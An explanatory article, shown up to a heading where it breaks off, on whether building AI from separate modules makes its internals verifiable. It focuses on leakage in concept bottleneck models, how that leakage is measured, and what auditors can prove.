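# Does building AI from separately trained modules make its internals verifiable?

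## What is the proposal, and what would count as verifying a model?

A modular AI system is made of parts with stated jobs. One part might recognize objects in a camera image, another might predict how they will move, and another might choose what to do about it. Engineers have long built cars and computer programs this way, partly because they can check a component before they rely on the whole. But developers of modern AI mostly take one large neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers, and train it as a single piece. Some AI safety researchers have proposed going back to parts with stated jobs, so that people could check what happens inside an AI system as well as its output.

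### Why an ordinary network is hard to inspect

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a simple function of the total. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developer chooses the data and the measure of error, but training determines what each unit computes.

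Training divides the work within a network in whatever way happens to lower the error, and that division may not match one a person would choose. A single unit can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. (A monosemantic unit responds to one.) Researchers have many tools for examining such a network after training, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in them. Many of the tools rely on a simplified stand-in for the network, so their explanations can differ from the real computation. Tools that intervene directly on internal parts are more faithful, but they yield small, local findings that are hard to combine into an account of the whole network.

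*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on their training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, and that they may then behave differently on new inputs. If so, a developer cannot tell from good test results alone which of the two networks they have.

### Modules and interfaces

A module is a part of an AI system that has a stated job. It has either its own parameters (the adjustable numbers) or its own calls to a model, for example when a program runs the same language model several times with different instructions. An interface is the declared channel through which one module passes information to another.

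*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) includes a toy task that illustrates this. Each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the network must give the last digit of their sum. An ordinary small network, trained as one piece, got about 92% of these right. A modular version would have one module for the left digit, one for the right digit and an adder, and its interface would carry only the two digits.

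Larger systems are commonly divided into a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a planner, which uses those predictions to choose an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues that this separation is useful in practice because engineers can tell whether a failure came from a bad prediction or a bad objective. Developers often train the two together, however, so separate roles do not imply separate training. Commercial-style agents now have coarser modules. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists a core language model, a memory, planners, routers that pick software tools, and verifiers, and finds that this division works best when the modules exchange explicit documents such as plans and checklists.

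### Three routes to modular structure

Developers can train the parts separately and join them afterwards, so that no module receives a learning signal from the modules it will later work with. In the digit example, a developer would train one module on left-hand digits and the other on right-hand digits, with the correct digit as the target, and write the adder as a line of ordinary code. Each trained module's stated job is then also its training target. However, somebody has to know in advance what the parts should be and supply a target for each.

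Alternatively, developers train everything together on one overall objective (joint or end-to-end training) and add a constraint that pushes the network toward modular structure. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into blocks of units. For each image, only the block with the strongest response stays on. Two extra terms in the training objective reward choosing a block confidently for each image and using the blocks evenly across all images. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the ordinary network's, and kinds from the same broad category went to the same block about three times as often as chance would predict. The blocks did specialize, but the researchers identified their jobs only after training and had not specified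 them beforehand.

Constraints of this sort also differ in their effects. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that *topographic* training, which encourages neighboring units to behave alike, gathered the computation behind a prediction into tighter groups of units but did not make single units more monosemantic. Wiring is also a poor guide to function. In experiments reported in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), pairs of sparsely connected subnetworks could show little or no specialization even when they scored 0.35 on a standard measure of structural modularity, where the maximum possible score was 0.5.

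The remaining route is to train an ordinary network and look for modules in it afterwards. Filan and colleagues treated the network as a graph, with neurons as points and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links, and used an algorithm to split it into groups with strong links inside and weak links outside. Their score for a split into groups X₁ to Xₖ is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

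where W is the total strength of the links that leave a group and vol is the summed link strength of all the group's neurons. A low score means a clean split. With the 12 groups they used, the score cannot exceed 12, and their simplest networks began training at 10.2 to 10.4. Trained networks typically scored lower than untrained ones, and often lower than copies of themselves with the weights shuffled within each layer. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), adds a sober qualification: the trained networks are "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

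To test whether the groups do anything recognizable, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, switched off one group at a time and compared the damage with that from switching off random groups of the same size in the same layer. An unusually large share of the groups mattered a great deal to performance, yet the groups were not always more important than random ones on average. An analyst can use such a split to decide where to look first, but it does not supply labels that the parts could be checked against.

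### Where the proposal came from

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed an early version of the idea. A forum post called *Intelligence modules*, in circulation by March 2015, describes his then unpublished suggestion to split an AI into clearly designated pieces, such as one for motivation, one for probability estimates and one for models of the outside world. The main danger, according to the post, is that a module for understanding language might turn out to be a general intelligence with the goal of understanding language. Its label would then be accurate but leave out nearly everything important. Modules might also become so closely fitted to each other that they work only in one AI. Drexler's remedy was to require the shortest program that can do the job. The post also suggests adding noise, so that modules cannot depend on each other's exact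 form, and requiring each module to work when connected to modules from a different AI. No experiment backed these suggestions.

Drexler's published version, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute called *Reframing Superintelligence*, moved the module boundaries outward, so that each module is a whole AI service. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) summarizes the scheme: one service may provide a world model, another planning and another decisions, each with limited resources and a short-term goal, and the output of one can serve as input to the next. His later *The Open Agency Model* has some AI systems propose plans, others criticize them and others carry out the chosen actions, and *Role Architectures* gives language models specific roles with designated inputs and permitted actions. Today's agents divide their work in similar ways, though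 not necessarily because of Drexler. These versions no longer open up the inside of the model. People can read what the services send each other, but each service may be as opaque as any other network. The old danger also remains, because a service strong enough for a hard job may contain a general intelligence. Services too weak to contain one may not add up to something that competes with a single large system.

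In his 2020 post *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked how developers could find out before deploying a system whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He proposed understanding the algorithms that a network runs, and ideally training networks to be easier to understand. A commenter on the post distinguished two plans that are easy to confuse. In the first, developers build a few small networks that each do one thing, understand them thoroughly, assemble them into bigger modules, and continue until they reach general AI. In the second, they train one network end to end with a penalty that favors modularity, and then try to understand the result.

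The commenter accepted that building upward would let developers understand their systems as laptop makers understand laptops, but expected that developing modules one at a time would make those developers much less competitive. Regularizing (training with the penalty) keeps more of the benefits of end-to-end training, but developers must then work out how the system works, like people studying a laptop that fell from the sky before anyone had made one. The commenter also suggested combining the approaches by training a middling system end to end, working out what its modules do, and using them in training a smarter one.

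Cost was the other point of dispute. The commenter's rough estimate was that researchers had spent about ten person-years, or $2.5 million, on understanding one image classifier of a type that costs about $50 to train, which makes understanding 50,000 times as expensive as training. The commenter also listed reasons to lower that figure. Filan thought that later efforts would be cheaper because researchers had learned what to look for. He also thought that modules could help even without perfect understanding. Once developers have a description of a module under which the system would be safe, they can retrain that module to fit the description better. He hoped that if they retrained the modules independently, the remaining errors would be uncorrelated and would make the system perform worse rather than cause a catastrophe.

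Filan's own research took the regularizing approach and led to the clusterability work. He and his colleagues found a penalty that made a network more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, but the network had only three hidden layers of 64 units and its input images were 7 by 7 pixels. Rossigneux and Haroun report that a more recent penalty from the same family lowers accuracy and leaves the groups without meaningful roles.

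In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the London startup Conjecture announced that it would build AI by composing simpler systems that reason in humanlike steps, instead of training one powerful black box. It called computation that nobody understands "Magic", and proposed to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it was used. Components should not "leak", meaning that "no unaccounted for weirdness happens in the background by default". Conjecture conceded that this is a slower path to general AI. Readers complained that the proposal lacked a "how", and asked why anyone would adopt such systems if end-to-end training gave stronger ones. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) added a little more detail, proposing to train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly, and build the most specific module that can do each job.

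In February 2024 the company's head, Connor Leahy, wrote that its staff of 20 were "all in" on the approach. Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, describes hybrids of language models and ordinary software that perform basic cognitive steps "with perfect accuracy", and mentions first business customers, but gives no measurements. By that December, Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, put Cognitive Emulation last of five phases, after infrastructure and a new programming language. Conjecture's *Tactics* describes the product the company offered as a foundation, a tool for writing AI workflows in which users can review every step. Conjecture clearly described what a modular AI should be like, but published no evidence that a capable one can be built.

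### Degrees of checking

"Verify" can mean several things, and the two-digit classifier shows how far apart they are. Take the ordinary version, trained as one piece.

Inspection means looking at a network's structure and forming an account of how it works. An analyst might find a group of neurons whose strong connections come mostly from the left half of the image, and conclude that the group probably handles the left-hand digit. In an audit, people or tools also search for faults. The auditor could switch off that group and see whether the network still responds to the right-hand digit, or try unusual handwriting until the network makes a mistake. Finding a fault proves that it exists, but finding none is only evidence that there are none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard and how cleverly the auditor looked.

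If the classifier labels 92% of a few thousand new test images correctly, then 92% is a sound estimate of its accuracy on images from the same source. The test doesn't guarantee that accuracy on images from anywhere else.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification on every input in a stated range. For this classifier, one could try to prove that changing the brightness of a given image's pixels by up to 1% never changes the answer. The proof would cover every such change, which are too many to test individually. It would not show that the answer is right, because nobody has a formula that specifies which arrays of pixels depict a seven.

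The adder in the modular version can receive only 100 different pairs of digits, so anyone can prove that it works by running all 100, which is an advantage of the modular design. The two modules that turn pixels into digits are as hard to specify as ever, so modularity confines the difficulty to them but doesn't remove it.

### Three requirements

The advantage holds only under conditions, and any design that claims it has to meet them.

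**Each module does its stated job.** If a developer trains the digit modules jointly, with only the final sum as the target, the left module could learn to report its digit plus one and the right module its digit minus one (with 9 wrapping round to 0). Both labels would then be false, even though every answer would be correct. A module can also do more than its stated job, like the language parser with a general intelligence inside. A module is semantically clean when it carries the information its label names and no other.

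**Information passes only through the interface.** If the left module passes ten decimal scores instead of one digit, the decimals can carry extra information, a problem known as leakage. Information may also reach the output through a side channel, a path that bypasses the interface. Designers sometimes add one on purpose to preserve performance, as in the hybrid models that Gao and colleagues describe. In either case, the 100-case proof no longer covers the adder that is running.

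**Guarantees about the parts yield a guarantee about the whole.** Filan and colleagues say modularity is attractive because analysts can study each module and combine what they learn. In the toy case, if each of the two digit modules errs on at most 4% of images and the adder is exact, the system errs on at most 8% of inputs, whether or not the modules tend to fail together. But the 4% limit has to hold for the images the combined system receives. When one module's output determines the next one's input, the second module may receive inputs outside the range on which anyone checked it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued more generally that a person may understand every part of a system and still not understand the whole.

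## Does a concept bottleneck show what the model relied on?

A concept bottleneck model is the simplest modular network, with two modules and one interface. The first module predicts named concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space" in a knee x-ray, and the second computes the answer from those predictions alone. Each value passed between them is labeled with a concept, so a doctor who receives a grade of severe arthritis should be able to see which findings produced it and object if one is wrong. This works only if each value carries information about its named concept and nothing else, and if no information bypasses the concepts. Researchers have been testing both conditions since 2020.

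### Two modules and two losses

Versions of the idea for recognizing faces and animals date from 2009, but ordinary end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with a method for converting an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model.

The concept encoder, g, takes an image x and produces a list ĉ of k numbers, one for each concept. The label predictor, f, takes ĉ and produces the answer ŷ, so ŷ = f(g(x)). To build the pair, a developer resizes one layer of an ordinary network to k units and collects training images that people have labeled with both the true concepts c and the true answer y. Nobody has to supply concept labels once the model is in use.

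Training relies on two losses, or measures of error. The concept loss L_C compares the predicted concepts with the true ones, and the task loss L_Y compares the predicted answer with the true one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- *Independent training.* The encoder learns from the concept loss alone. The label predictor learns to get from the true concepts to the answer, and receives the encoder's output only when the finished model is in use.
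- *Sequential training.* The encoder learns in the same way. The label predictor then learns from the encoder's predictions, mistakes included.
- *Joint training.* Both modules learn together to minimize L_Y + λL_C. The developer chooses λ: a large value gives priority to correct concepts, and at zero the model is an ordinary network.

One test used 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical findings as concepts and an arthritis severity grade from 0 to 3 as the answer. The other used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color, as concepts. The arthritis column below gives the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical size of a mistake, measured in grades.

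| Training | Arthritis grade, error | Species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on x-rays. On birds it lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points, and joint training recovered most of the loss. Koh and colleagues attributed the recovery to joint training's ability to adjust the concepts to suit the task, which is a concern if the concepts need to keep their meaning.

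The main attraction was that users could intervene by overwriting a predicted concept they disagreed with and letting the label predictor recompute the answer. Correcting two of the ten x-ray findings reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others with no corrections, but it did best with all ten corrected, as one would expect, since its label predictor had learned from true concept values.

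On the bird task, the sequential and joint models pass unbounded raw scores across the interface. No particular score means "present", so the researchers had to choose stand-ins. They used the 95th percentile of a concept's scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that passed probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but its error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

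In one control experiment, Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ at only 0.01 and found that replacing its predicted findings with the true ones made its answers slightly worse. This implies that the label predictor was using the predicted findings for something other than what their names describe.

### How a correct concept can carry a second message

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose the concept is "black wings", and it counts as present whenever its score exceeds 0.5. The encoder gives black-winged birds a score of 0.99 if they are photographed over water and 0.90 if they are photographed over land. Both count as present, so concept accuracy is 100%, and a person checking the concepts sees no difference. But the label predictor receives the scores themselves. If two species have black wings and only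 one lives at sea, the label predictor can use the difference between 0.90 and 0.99 to tell them apart by the background.

Joint training encourages this arrangement. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a correct score of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a correct score of 0.90 gives about 0.11. If both backgrounds are equally common, sending the extra bit adds about 0.05 to the average concept loss. If the bit settles a choice between two equally likely species, it reduces the task loss by ln 2, or about 0.69. Sending it therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 14. The encoder could also send the same bit with scores of 0.990 and 0.999, which would add only about a tenth as much concept loss. Raising λ therefore discourages leakage but doesn't rule it out.

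Information theory makes the definition exact. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of it, and Y for the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives these conditions:

Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

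Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

The right-hand sides are needed because true concepts are informative too. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so even a clean score for wings gives some information about tails. Only information beyond what the true concept provides counts as leakage. In the example, both species have black wings, so the true concept provides zero bits about which species is in the picture, while the score provides one.

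### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, narrowed the x-ray bottleneck to a single finding and trained a separate model for each of the ten. Predicting the grade from the true value of that one finding gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, and a working bottleneck should have similar errors. The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten findings. For the tenth finding, the true value gave an error of 0.80 and the joint model 0.44. Independent and sequential models had errors of 0.56 to 0.79, much closer to those from the true values.

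Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only training method that delivers the intended benefits of concept bottlenecks. They also drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, and found that the maps for the concept "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, even under independent training. This evidence is weaker, because they suspected that saliency methods are poorly suited to the purpose.

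A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur without joint training. Their task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the images included no fours or fives. The true answer to both concepts was therefore always "no", so a predictor given the true answers could do no better than 50%. The researchers first trained the encoder without odd or even labels. When they then trained a label predictor on the encoder's scores, it was right 69% of the time.

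A concept score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four", so digits that look more like a four score higher. The scores for four and five together place each image on a rough map, and the label predictor learns which regions of the map hold odd digits. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect as a projection, in which an encoder that compresses images into a few continuous numbers preserves some of their original arrangement. The label predictor used the scores to help tell odd digits from even ones, even though the encoder was never trained to provide that information.

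A concept model can be accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of possible images with random planes and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. With continuous scores for 100 such concepts, a model told odd numbers from even ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 99% for a network that received the pixels. A concept model's accuracy is therefore not evidence that its named concepts are relevant to the task.

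### Measuring leakage

Accuracy on ordinary tests cannot reveal the problem. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that look identical on such tests. Two joint models for images of simple 3D shapes, which differed only in λ, both scored 100% on the concepts and the task. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model matched the accuracy that a label predictor trained on true concepts can reach, while the other fell 67 percentage points below it. In two further pairs, the gaps were 30 and 14 points.

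An auditor can run this test, but its results are lopsided. A model that gets worse when it receives true concepts must be leaking, while a model that responds well may be leaking too. Parisini and colleagues therefore proposed scores that measure the excess information directly. For concept i, their concepts-task leakage is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. A value of 0.2 means that the predicted concept supplies an extra fifth of the information needed to determine the answer. A second score, for inter-concept leakage, compares how much the predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do.

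The concepts-task score correlated with the damage from interventions in all eight data settings, with statistically significant correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. An older measure of impurity did worse in every setting. On images of skin lesions, where the concepts-task score had its weakest correlation (0.49), the older measure's correlation was about zero.

Parisini and colleagues also tested what makes leakage worse. Removing some relevant concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a label predictor too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, because the encoder made up for what the label predictor could not compute. Designers often choose a simple linear label predictor so that people can read its weights, but this result means those weights may apply to inputs that are harder to interpret. Raising λ reduced leakage until it levelled off above zero.

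The concepts-task score examines one concept at a time, so it would miss a message that two concepts carry only in combination. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, used all the concepts at once:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Leakage is the information about the answer that the predicted concepts add to the true concepts. To estimate it, the researchers trained one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict the answer from the true and predicted concepts together. If the second classifier does better, the difference comes from leakage.

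Makonnen and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage, using 500 to 10,000 examples and either 50 or 200 concepts. In nearly every setting the estimates fell as the built-in leakage fell, but their quality depended heavily on the classifier. Boosted decision trees gave fairly steady estimates, while random forests often gave negative ones, although leakage cannot be negative. They did not test the measure on real data. An estimate near zero means that the classifier used found no leakage, and a different classifier might have found some.

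*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage more bluntly, as any accuracy above what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts. By that standard, the odd-or-even model leaked 19 percentage points. The definition is easy to apply when the true concepts predict the label poorly, but it can't detect leakage when they predict it perfectly. In the bird data, every bird of a species has the same attribute labels, and the full set of true attributes identifies the species perfectly, so the best possible predictor scores 100% and no model can exceed it, however much it leaks.

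### Attempts to seal the bottleneck

Rounding the concept values before passing them on removes the extra bit, because 0.90 and 0.99 both become 1. Rounding works best with independent training, because each fixes a problem that the other doesn't.

Independent training alone doesn't remove the decimals, which can still shift the answer even though the label predictor has never learned to exploit them. If the concepts are only rounded, the encoder's mistakes still carry information. Koh and colleagues' encoder has an error rate of 3.4% across 112 attributes, so it gets nearly four wrong in a typical photograph, and a label predictor trained on its output could learn that a certain mistake tends to go with a certain species. A label predictor trained on true concepts can't learn this, because its training data doesn't contain those mistakes. When Parisini and colleagues measured models that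 combined independent training with rounding, the leakage scores did not differ significantly from zero on any dataset.

Mahinpei and colleagues doubted that rounding could ever be enough, because 100 random yes-or-no concepts still gave 78% accuracy at telling odd from even. Under the mutual-information definitions, this is not leakage, since the true values of those concepts carry the same information. It is still a problem, because a long list of clean concepts can together identify the image, even if none of them is relevant to the question.

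Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to remove the extra information during training. They point out that the usual concept loss rewards a value for containing its concept and never penalizes it for containing anything else. In principle, one value could encode the entire image. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models add a third term to the training objective, which becomes

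task loss + β · concept loss + γ · Σⱼ D_KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

Here zⱼ is the model's internal value for concept j, and D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The distribution p(zⱼ | x) describes the value given the whole image, while q(zⱼ | cⱼ) describes it given only the true concept. The term is zero when the image adds no information about zⱼ beyond the true concept. For yes-or-no concepts, it pulls every "present" value toward +3 and every "absent" value toward −3. The model also adds random noise to the values, which blurs small differences between them. The black-winged birds over water and over land would get nearly the same score.

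To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some facts about the images from the concept list. They then measured the share of the uncertainty about those facts that the internal values removed, beyond what the concepts already explained. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with the minimal version at its strictest setting, counting only withheld facts that could help with the task.

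| Images | Leaked, ordinary | Leaked, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Simple objects (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Mammals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the simple objects, the minimal version eliminated the leak completely, and its accuracy collapsed. Two rival designs that pass on only rounded concepts fell to almost the same level, at 24.2% and 29.7%. This agreement suggests that the named concepts alone could not support much higher accuracy, and that the ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from leaked information. The ordinary bottleneck models had even kept facts irrelevant to the task, such as an object's orientation, which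 the minimal version dropped entirely.

The method worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strict setting lowered accuracy by three points and removed almost none of the leak. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied images. Concept accuracy, however, fell by at most half a point. Interventions also became more dependable. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the ordinary bottleneck's errors, while the minimal models kept improving.

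Kalampalikis and colleagues changed the interface itself by letting the developer specify which concepts may influence which answers and cutting all other connections. In their clothing example, "T-shirt" depends only on the concept "tops". They report less leakage, and someone tracing an error has fewer paths to follow. However, cutting connections only limits which answers a concept's value can influence, and the value can still carry extra information through the permitted connections.

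In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the list of concepts with ordinary text. A fixed image-to-text model writes several captions for each image, a program deletes the class names, and a separately trained classifier predicts the answer from the remaining words. Cagliyan and colleagues call this design free of leakage by construction. The classifier receives no pixels and cannot influence how the captions are written, but this is sequential training, the regime in which Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage. A captioner that tends to choose one adjective for seabirds and another for land birds would pass on information that neither adjective states. A reader could at least see every word the classifier received.

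### Why a sealed bottleneck loses accuracy

A model without leakage can match an ordinary network only if the concepts are complete. The condition is

I(Y; X | C) = 0

where X is the input. Once someone knows the true concepts, the image must tell them nothing more about the answer. When the image determines the concepts, the information it holds about the answer splits into two parts:

I(Y; X) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C)

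A sealed bottleneck has access only to the first part. Training cannot recover the second part because the true concepts do not contain it.

A toy problem from Mahinpei and colleagues shows the size of the loss. The answer is "yes" when at least two of three independent facts are true, and each fact is true half the time. The model has concepts for only two of them. Half the time those two agree, which settles the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the missing fact, and the model can do no better than chance, so its best possible accuracy is 75%. The answer carries one bit of information, and the two concepts supply half a bit.

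A network given the true values of the two concepts reached exactly 75% accuracy. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model with the same two concepts exceeded 90%, because its concept scores also encoded a relevant fact that neither concept covered. The researchers also added an unlabeled unit to the model, hoping that it would learn the missing fact and that the concept scores would no longer encode it. The unit did not reliably learn the fact, and it sometimes picked up information about the two named concepts.

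Missing concepts can be just as much of a problem in real datasets. When Parisini and colleagues removed a substantial part of the concept list, the highest accuracy achievable from the true concepts fell from 100% to 84% for birds, and by about the same amount for skin lesions. They also describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. If the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, and no concept covers that, training may make the tumor grade score encode that information too. A doctor who then corrects the grade would unknowingly erase the model's only information about the spread.

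They advise training a flexible label predictor on the true concepts before building anything else. If the predictor isn't accurate enough, and nobody can supply more concepts, they conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the same condition but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Concept labels are expensive, and designers rarely know in advance which concepts a task will need, so concept sets are usually incomplete. Even with concept lists generated by language models, concept models still perform worse than ordinary networks. Espinosa Zarlenga also cites user studies to argue that people do not want to give up much accuracy for a better explanation. A practical concept model therefore has to let through some information outside its concepts, and the designer has to make that harmless.

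On this account, leakage is *benign* if each concept's representation splits into a part that stands for the concept and a residual part, and the split meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that, given the concepts C, the residuals R carry about as much information about the label Y as the input X does, or I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). *Localization* means that everything a concept contributes to the predicted label is in the part that an intervention changes. A user who corrects "black wings" then changes what the label predictor receives about the wings and leaves the rest unchanged.

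Localization is hard to train for directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga instead adds a loss for sufficiency. During training, the developer sets all the concepts to their true values, leaves the residual information in place, and penalizes wrong answers. Independent training is the limiting case in which this loss outweighs everything else. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training for sufficiency should also produce localization, because using the corrected concepts is simpler than encoding the same facts again elsewhere.

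The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the attributes. A hybrid model had 22 concept units and 500 unlabeled units that formed a side channel. When trained with the new loss, it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without leakage. The hybrid's concept predictions were practically as good, and it responded better to corrections. Without the new loss, a hybrid of this size barely responded to corrections.

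Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights in each model's label predictor for each species. On average, the hybrid and the leak-free model shared 4.31 of the five. Two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, so the difference between the hybrid and the leak-free model is within random variation. A hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01. The argument is that anyone who counts the leak-free model as interpretable has little reason not to count the hybrid. When the concept list is incomplete, even a leak-free model explains the answer only in part, and it makes many more mistakes.

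This is a good argument against the claim that leaky models must ignore human corrections, but it is much less convincing as an account of what the hybrid relied on. The gap of almost 26 points means that the hybrid was right and the concept-only model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. Because both models predicted the concepts equally well, most of that improvement almost certainly came from the 500 unlabeled units. Comparing the five largest weights leaves out the other 517, whose contributions can add up. The size of a weight also means little unless we know the typical size of the value it multiplies.

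Interventions may even work well because of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga counts concept embedding models among the leaky models that accept corrections. These models compute two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the list matching the truth carried more information about the answer than the other one. Correcting a concept on those datasets therefore also gave the label predictor extra information about the answer. In earlier experiments, removing up to 90% of the bird attributes left these models' accuracy practically unchanged.

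Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts as legitimate the safety objection that a leaky model may base its answers on accidental patterns, such as the background of a photograph. The paper doesn't try to refute this objection because all deep networks share the problem. That is true, but avoiding the problem is a large part of why an auditor would want a concept bottleneck.

### What an auditor can establish

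An auditor might have to make sure that a hospital's x-ray model does not use scanner type, which may differ between wards with sicker and healthier patients.

If the model passes continuous scores, the auditor can round them before they reach the label predictor and count how many answers change. Each changed answer depended on the decimals that rounding removed. If the model has a side channel, the auditor can hold the named concepts fixed and substitute the unlabeled values from another patient's x-ray. If the answer changes, this also proves that the model used something besides the concepts.

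Neither test identifies what that something was. To find out, the auditor needs a specific candidate to test, such as scanner type. Almudévar and colleagues trained classifiers to recover withheld facts from a model's internal values, and an auditor could do the same for scanner type, given x-rays with the scanner recorded. If the classifier succeeds, the information is available in those values, but the model may not use it. If it fails, a different classifier might still recover the scanner type, or the model might rely on something else the auditor hasn't tested.

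If a model is trained independently, rounds its concepts to yes or no, and has no side channel, an auditor can prove that only those yes-or-no values affected the final answer. Ten concepts allow 1,024 combinations, and the auditor can list the model's answer to each. Twenty-two allow about 4.2 million, which a computer can still run through quickly. With 112, a complete list is impossible, but if the label predictor is linear, its weights show how much each concept counts. However, in the experiment with 22 bird attributes, independent training reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 47.6%.

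Even this guarantee covers only what happens after the concepts are computed. The encoder that computes them is still an ordinary network, and it may predict a bone spur partly because of which scanner took the image. Jointly trained encoders can also learn the wrong meaning for a concept, a problem researchers call reasoning shortcuts.

An experiment by Koh and colleagues shows how much an image's background can affect a concept model. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the independently trained concept model misidentified 48%. The bottleneck helped because species with different backgrounds share attributes, which weakens the link between any one attribute and any one background. But the concept model got 7.2% of the attributes wrong, about twice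 its error rate on the original photographs. Its label predictor never received the image, so any effect of the background on its answers came through the named attributes.

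## Do modules learn the jobs their designers gave them?

Concept bottleneck models learn their concepts from labels, which are expensive. Designers of other modular systems therefore often assign each module a job but train the whole system only on final answers, relying on the structure to make each module learn its job. This can fail. In the two-digit classifier described earlier, the modules could get both digits wrong and still produce the right answer every time.

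Researchers have studied this question most closely in neuro-symbolic AI, where a neural network recognizes concepts and logical rules written by people derive the answer from those concepts. The rules usually stay fixed during training, so only the network has to learn its job.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

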